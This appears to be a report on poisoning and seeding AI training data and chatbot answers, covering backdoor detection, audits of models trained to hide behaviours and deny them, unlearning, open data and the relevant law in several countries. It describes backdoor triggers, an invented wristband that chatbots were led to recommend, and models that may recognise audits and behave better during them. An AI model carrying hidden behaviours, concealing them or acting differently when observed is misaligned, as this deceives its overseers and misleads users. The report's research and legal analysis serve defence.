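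Other methods give investigators a hint without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to requests disguised as role-play with an old-fashioned character. That would be a useful clue, although none of those requests set off the backdoor.

### Questioning the model

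Behavioural audits look for bad behaviour of any kind, so they can in principle find belief shifts as well as backdoors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test how well such audits work. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, then trained it not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

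With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool gave the model many different openings to continue as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. Tools for inspecting the model's internal activity helped less.

The results were better for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, as a model would from planted web pages. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83–87% of those audits. But each of these models had been fine-tuned on 40,000 such documents, which probably made its behaviour much stronger than a few hundred scattered pages would. An audit also counted as a success if one guess in ten was correct, so a real investigator might have to follow nine false leads for each true one.

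Audits also tend to find the problems that their questions cover. Using ordinary chat, the investigator detected a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When the researchers supplied conversations from a standard set of test scenarios, the figures were 37 and 41. Using several kinds of audit is therefore better than repeating one.

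*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that worked on all seven *AuditBench* models in its main test. The researchers had chosen these seven from 13 because each showed its hidden behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. This screening was sensible for a clean experiment, but it would have excluded an effect as weak as the two- or three-point brand preference that survived post-training in the largest model tested by Graf and colleagues.

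Developers audit their models before release, and Anthropic's system card includes an automated behavioural audit. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a model that recognizes an audit could in principle behave better during it.

### Removing what the model has learned

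If an audit finds a problem, the developer can try further training on clean data, which weakens many backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), triggers planted at low rates worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after reinforcement learning. The developer doesn't need to know what text was planted to try this, but can't be sure that it has worked without knowing what to test.

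Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular documents without retraining the model. For example, a developer can reverse the usual training adjustment so that the model becomes worse at predicting those documents. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example and a fairly generous amount of computing power, but none could undo every type of attack.

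*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", helps explain this result. Poisoning works through the general behaviour a model learns from the examples, and unlearning can remove their wording but leave the behaviour. If someone planted a thousand reviews of the Brindle kettle, a model that had unlearned them might be unable to quote any of them and still recommend the kettle.

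A developer would rarely have a complete list of the planted documents. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* manipulated 1% of the training data in its experiments. Even discarding 80% of these examples and retraining from scratch did not remove the harm, though one unlearning method removed one kind of backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. Retraining might work better against a small attack. If a developer found 200 of 250 planted documents, the remaining 50 would probably be too few to create the backdoor in the retrained model.

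Developers can repair a model more directly when they know what kind of behaviour to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. The researchers found internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, and they could suppress the switch by turning off certain features. But the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour, and the researchers already knew the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which a specialized form of training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. So far, these methods reduce the risk in particular tests but can't certify that a model is free of backdoors.

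### Does open data help attackers more than auditors?

Anyone can download the Olmo team's filters and practice an attack on them. Graf and colleagues point out that this could make open projects easier targets than commercial models. Their own practice attacks did not significantly improve the survival of planted comments, but a more skilled attacker might do better.

The benefits of openness are easier to demonstrate. Graf and colleagues could measure the weakness in comment sections only because Dolma 3's filters are public, and Waight and colleagues found state propaganda in CulturaX because they could search it. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to rehearse, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding problems that a company has missed or does not want to discuss.

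Developers can publish some details of their training data and filters while keeping others secret. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of the addresses, captions and hashes in a dataset, so that everyone can check they received the same version. A company could also let approved researchers search its training data while keeping its filter thresholds secret. The evidence so far favours giving auditors more access, since the help that openness gives attackers is still mostly hypothetical.

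### Who gets left out

A developer could avoid many of these problems by training only on a list of trusted publishers. But the list would probably leave out an honest new website that tests kettles, and the maker of the Brindle could still buy a sponsored article in a listed newspaper. Established publishers would also gain influence over what models learn, whether or not they were more accurate.

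Speakers of smaller languages could lose even more. Their languages most need protection because planted text can dominate them more easily, but they also have the least text to spare. Suppose a filter wrongly removes a million documents from a dataset of a billion, and half of those removed are in a language with only 10 million documents, perhaps because the filter's developers tested it mainly on English. The filter would then have removed 5% of that language's documents but only 0.1% of the whole dataset.

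Strict lists could also strengthen the propaganda they are meant to exclude. In a country where the government controls the press, the established publishers are mostly state media, and the government's critics may write on small blogs or from abroad. A developer who trusted only large, long-standing news sites in Turkmen would probably remove much of the text that contradicts Turkmenistan's government. To avoid this, the developer would need people who read the language and know its publishers, which costs far more per document than another automatic filter.

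## What the law says about shaping training data

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to forbid publishing something merely because AI systems will learn from it. Liability usually depends on older rules, such as those against deceiving customers, lying about a rival, hiding a foreign government's role or damaging a computer. Unlike a data filter, which works only from the text, a court or regulator can also ask who wrote it, who paid for it and why.

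### Fake reviews and hidden adverts

The main American law against covert marketing is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and since October 2024 has also had a rule on reviews and testimonials. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter for suspected offenders, reproduces the rule. Under the rule, a business may not write or sell a review by someone who doesn't exist, hasn't used the product, or misrepresents their experience with it. It also may not buy reviews that it should have known were fake, or pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

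Two other provisions fit GEO closely. A business may not present a website it controls as a source of independent opinions about products like its own. The makers of the Brindle kettle would therefore take a serious risk by spreading a thousand recommendations across seemingly unrelated sites, even if every page was accurate. Businesses also may not buy fake signs of popularity, such as likes or comments from bots.

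Both brands and advertising agencies can be liable under the rule, but ordinary consumers can't, according to the FTC staff's answers to common questions. The ban on fake reviews covers false accounts of an experience, but not false opinions. An agency breaks the rule if it invents a customer who has used the Brindle kettle every day for a year. It isn't a violation of the rule for a real customer to call the kettle wonderful while privately disliking it, although hiding a payment from the manufacturer could still violate section 5.

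Competitors, forum moderators and misled shoppers can't sue under the rule, so its effect depends on how often the authorities use it. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that for more than a year the only significant public sign of enforcement was a set of ten warning letters. In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children and teenagers taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written. It also accused the company of using bots to post comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC's final order requires TruHeight and its two owners to pay $750,000 of a $4 million judgment. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued a company over fake reviews of nonexistent local repair firms.

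Neither case concerned chatbots, but the rule doesn't require a human audience on a particular website, so the same conduct aimed at AI answers could break it. The FTC has been more lenient towards companies that make writing tools. Mondaq reports that the agency reversed its action against Rytr, whose AI assistant could generate fake reviews, after deciding that its complaint was legally inadequate and its order unduly burdened innovation.

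### False claims about a rival

A company can sue a competitor for false advertising under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the US federal trademark statute. It has to show that the advert made a false or misleading factual claim and harmed its business. Calling the Brindle "a wonderful kettle" is usually safe because nobody can prove it wrong, but calling it "the quietest kettle on sale" is riskier because a rival could disprove that with a sound meter.

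Defamation law covers false factual statements that damage someone's reputation, such as an invented report that a rival's kettle caught fire. In England and Wales, a company must also show serious financial loss. American courts often hold authors responsible for repetition they could reasonably have foreseen. Someone who wrote a lie so that chatbots would repeat it would struggle to argue that the repetition was unforeseeable. The victim might have difficulty proving where the chatbot got the claim, but can also sue over the original post.

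Suing the AI company is harder. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that its answers could be wrong.

### Chinese fines for paid seeding

China has acted more directly against companies that seed AI answers. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme accused GEO companies of manipulating chatbots by mass-producing promotional articles (CGTN, 2026). *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链* (Chen Guici, 2026) describes the test, in which an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and software wrote articles praising its "quantum entanglement sensing". Within two hours of publication, a chatbot was repeating the invented claims. After the insider posted 11 articles over three days, two chatbots recommended the wristband. The programme called this poisoning,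 though the chatbots had evidently found the articles by searching rather than through training.

A lawyer whom Chen Guici interviewed said that Chinese law didn't specify whether GEO counted as advertising. The status of paid search results was similarly unclear until the death of Wei Zexi, a student with cancer who had spent almost 200,000 yuan at a hospital he found near the top of Baidu's results. The scandal led to rules that treat paid search results as adverts and require them to be labelled. GEO has no equivalent rule yet, but *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (Johnson, 2026) lists existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights that could cover much of it.

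Local regulators have begun to use those laws. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”* reports that in June a Beijing district fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for inventing statistics about itself, including a 49% market share. The regulator considered this interference with AI search products. In October, Shenzhen's regulator announced a fine of the same size for a company that had studied chatbots' preferences and posted invented industry ratings on several social platforms. The Shenzhen regulator treated this as false advertising under Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

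A violation is easier to prove under Shenzhen's approach. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, explain that a false ranking can be illegal even if no chatbot cited it and no customer believed it. To prove interference, a regulator must show what technical method the company used and how it disrupted the service. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may be working normally, so one wrong answer does not prove interference.

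Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi consider honest GEO lawful, no matter how often a company repeats its message. They are less certain about a large campaign of selective claims that are each true but together misleading. The thousand accurate Brindle pages could be such a campaign if they mentioned only the kettle's strengths.

The Cyberspace Administration of China also added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against AI abuses, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes a five-part standard that the advertising industry issued in September, which covers how to measure GEO, write contracts for it and distinguish it from manipulation. But fines of $7,000 are unlikely to end a trade worth billions of yuan. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found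 that companies were still selling the service in June, under names such as "source management".

### Working for a foreign government

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register, disclose their contracts and label their material. It doesn't ban propaganda or require it to be true. Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, registered its work for Israel, and he told the Washington Examiner that he had been transparent about it. The contract measures success partly by "sentiment movement" among the people the campaign reaches.

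The labels may not reach chatbot users. Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes sites with only a few hundred visitors a month. When a reporter asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source, Drop Site reports. The chatbot could leave out the required notice even if every page of that site carried it. The law requires the foreign agent to label its work, but does not address chatbots that summarize that work.

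### Can a trap on one's own website damage a computer?

One offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is mainly a law against hacking, doesn't require breaking into a computer. Open Casebook's *CFAA and Web Scraping* reproduces section 1030(a)(5)(A), which applies to anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization. The Act defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

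A prosecutor could argue that a website transmits information whenever it answers a crawler, and that no AI company authorizes people to damage its model. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* cites legal scholars who think data poisoning could violate this provision. The website's owner could reply that the company requested the page, kept it after filtering and chose to train on it. The owner might add that a model isn't damaged when it learns from bad data, because it is working as designed.

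Intent would matter greatly. An artist who uses Nightshade can say they aimed to discourage unauthorized copying. Poison Fountain's organizers would have more trouble, since they openly intend harm, but prosecutors would still have to prove that some damage occurred.

The best-known CFAA rulings concern access to computers, so they don't settle the matter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Act narrowly. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that the Act's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to public websites, as Proskauer's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* explains. That finding helps companies that scrape public pages, but it doesn't address what those pages may contain. Proskauer's *CFAA authorization* describes a somewhat closer case, a 2018 dispute in Oregon over a flood of "dislikes" on a company's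 YouTube videos. It still differs from data poisoning, because whoever clicked "dislike" sent something to another company's channel, whereas the owner of a poisoned website waits for a crawler to visit.

The wording of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits data poisoning better. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts in relation to a computer by someone who intends to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court ruled that a company that accepts email doesn't consent to a flood of messages meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could similarly argue that an AI company that collects web pages doesn't consent to pages designed to spoil its model. But Lennon sent the emails to his victim, whereas an AI company collects the pages itself.

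No court in either country appears to have decided whether publishing bad data on one's own site can count as damaging a system that scrapes it. A joke or a mistaken article seems very unlikely to qualify, since that would make much of the web criminal. A site that secretly feeds faulty code only to AI crawlers, with the stated aim of harming their owners' models, is much more likely to qualify.

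### What developers must do in the EU

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming data poisoning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

This duty has not taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed most of the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

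Even then, Article 15 won't cover an ordinary chatbot that recommends kettles. It will cover a hiring system built on a commercial language model, but the company building it usually can't inspect the model's pretraining data. The company will have to rely on the model's developer and on tests that could easily miss a backdoor. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also provide adequate cybersecurity under Article 55, though that article doesn't mention data poisoning.

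Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Neither duty requires developers to look for planted text. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission can now fine developers who breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

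### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. They must publish a high-level summary of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the developer collected it and whether the developer cleaned it. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

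Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, arguing among other things that it forces the company to give away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that this is not a final ruling that the law is constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

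The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about their AI systems. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a high-level summary is not enough to investigate an attack. Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may still be unable to tell whether a model learned from a particular drawing. Anyone looking for planted text has the same problem.

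### Opt-outs, copyright and self-defence

People who spoil their data often call it self-defence against companies that take their work. The strength of that claim depends partly on whether the taking is illegal and whether the owner has another remedy.

In the EU, a website's request that crawlers stay away can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and companies that sign its voluntary code of practice also commit to obeying robots.txt. Research organizations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

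American law gives website owners less certainty. ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) explains that no single law covers scraping and that court decisions are often too narrow to provide clear principles. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) says owners can claim copyright infringement or breach of contract, among other things. But CircleID's *The hiQ Decision Legalized Infrastructure Theft* argues that the *hiQ* ruling took away their main defence and left them to pay for the traffic.

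Opt-outs can also fail for technical reasons. Common Crawl says its crawler obeys robots.txt and doesn't go behind paywalls. However, many news sites send the full article first and then run a program that checks whether the reader has a subscription. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run this program, so it saves the whole article. Not running such programs also keeps adverts out of the archive.

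When opt-outs work, they can make the remaining data worse. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that training data may shift towards low-quality or polarized material because some kinds of publisher block crawlers more than others.

Two American rulings from June 2025 weaken the claim that training on someone's work is theft. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found fair use but said that authors might win future cases with better evidence that AI-written books were reducing their sales. The authors in that case have asked to appeal, arguing that courts disagree on the issue, according to Law360's *Meta AI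 Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Both judges also refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as a relevant harm. Publishers can still sell licences, as Reddit has done, because developers want reliable access and fewer lawsuits, but an individual illustrator has much less to bargain with.

European courts have ruled differently in cases with different facts. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorized song lyrics. The same month, England's High Court ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. The photo agency Getty had dropped its complaint about the training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain.

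Even if a company clearly infringes copyright, the owner's usual remedy is to sue, and copyright law gives the owner no general right to damage the company's computers. Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade may not need such a right, because they are altering their own pictures, and someone who copies a picture uninvited can't normally demand an unaltered one. They would need to argue self-defence only if publishing the altered picture would otherwise be unlawful, and that argument would be risky because copyright law is unsettled.

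### Four cases

**An undisclosed forum post.** Suppose a marketer, posing as an ordinary customer, praises the Brindle kettle on Reddit. If the marketer falsely claims to have used it, the post probably breaks the FTC's rule. If the marketer really uses it and describes it accurately, hiding the connection with the manufacturer could still be deceptive under section 5. The FTC doesn't have to show that a chatbot repeated the post, but it does have to find out who wrote it. A clear disclosure would solve most of the legal problem.

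An artist who posts a picture altered with Nightshade on their own site appears to face little legal risk in the United States, because the picture still looks accurate to people and the artist can say the change was defensive. The risk is higher for someone who hides links to deliberately faulty code and announces that they intend to damage AI models. Someone who sells altered pictures to a developer as clean training data could also face claims for breach of contract or fraud, because the developer, unlike a company that scraped the pictures, would have paid for them and relied on the seller's description.

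DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in Common Crawl, but American law gives the authorities few ways to act against the network. The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to agents who work in the United States, so it doesn't cover editors in Russia. The First Amendment also protects Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, as the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). EU sanctions forbid companies to help distribute the output of certain Russian outlets, such as RT. It is unclear whether a company does this when its chatbot repeats an RT story that a Pravda site copied. A developer's decision to exclude the network from its training data probably matters more than any of these laws.

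Of the four cases, an attacker has the weakest defence when they plant text to create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when given a trigger. The trigger is strong evidence of intent, and the attacker can't easily claim to be protecting their own work. If the backdoor succeeds, the CFAA offence of intentional damage fits better than in the other three cases, though it is still untested. If the attacker uses the backdoor to steal money, prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which doesn't require proof of damage to the model. They would still have to trace the planted text to its author. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't prevent an AI company from suing the researchers.
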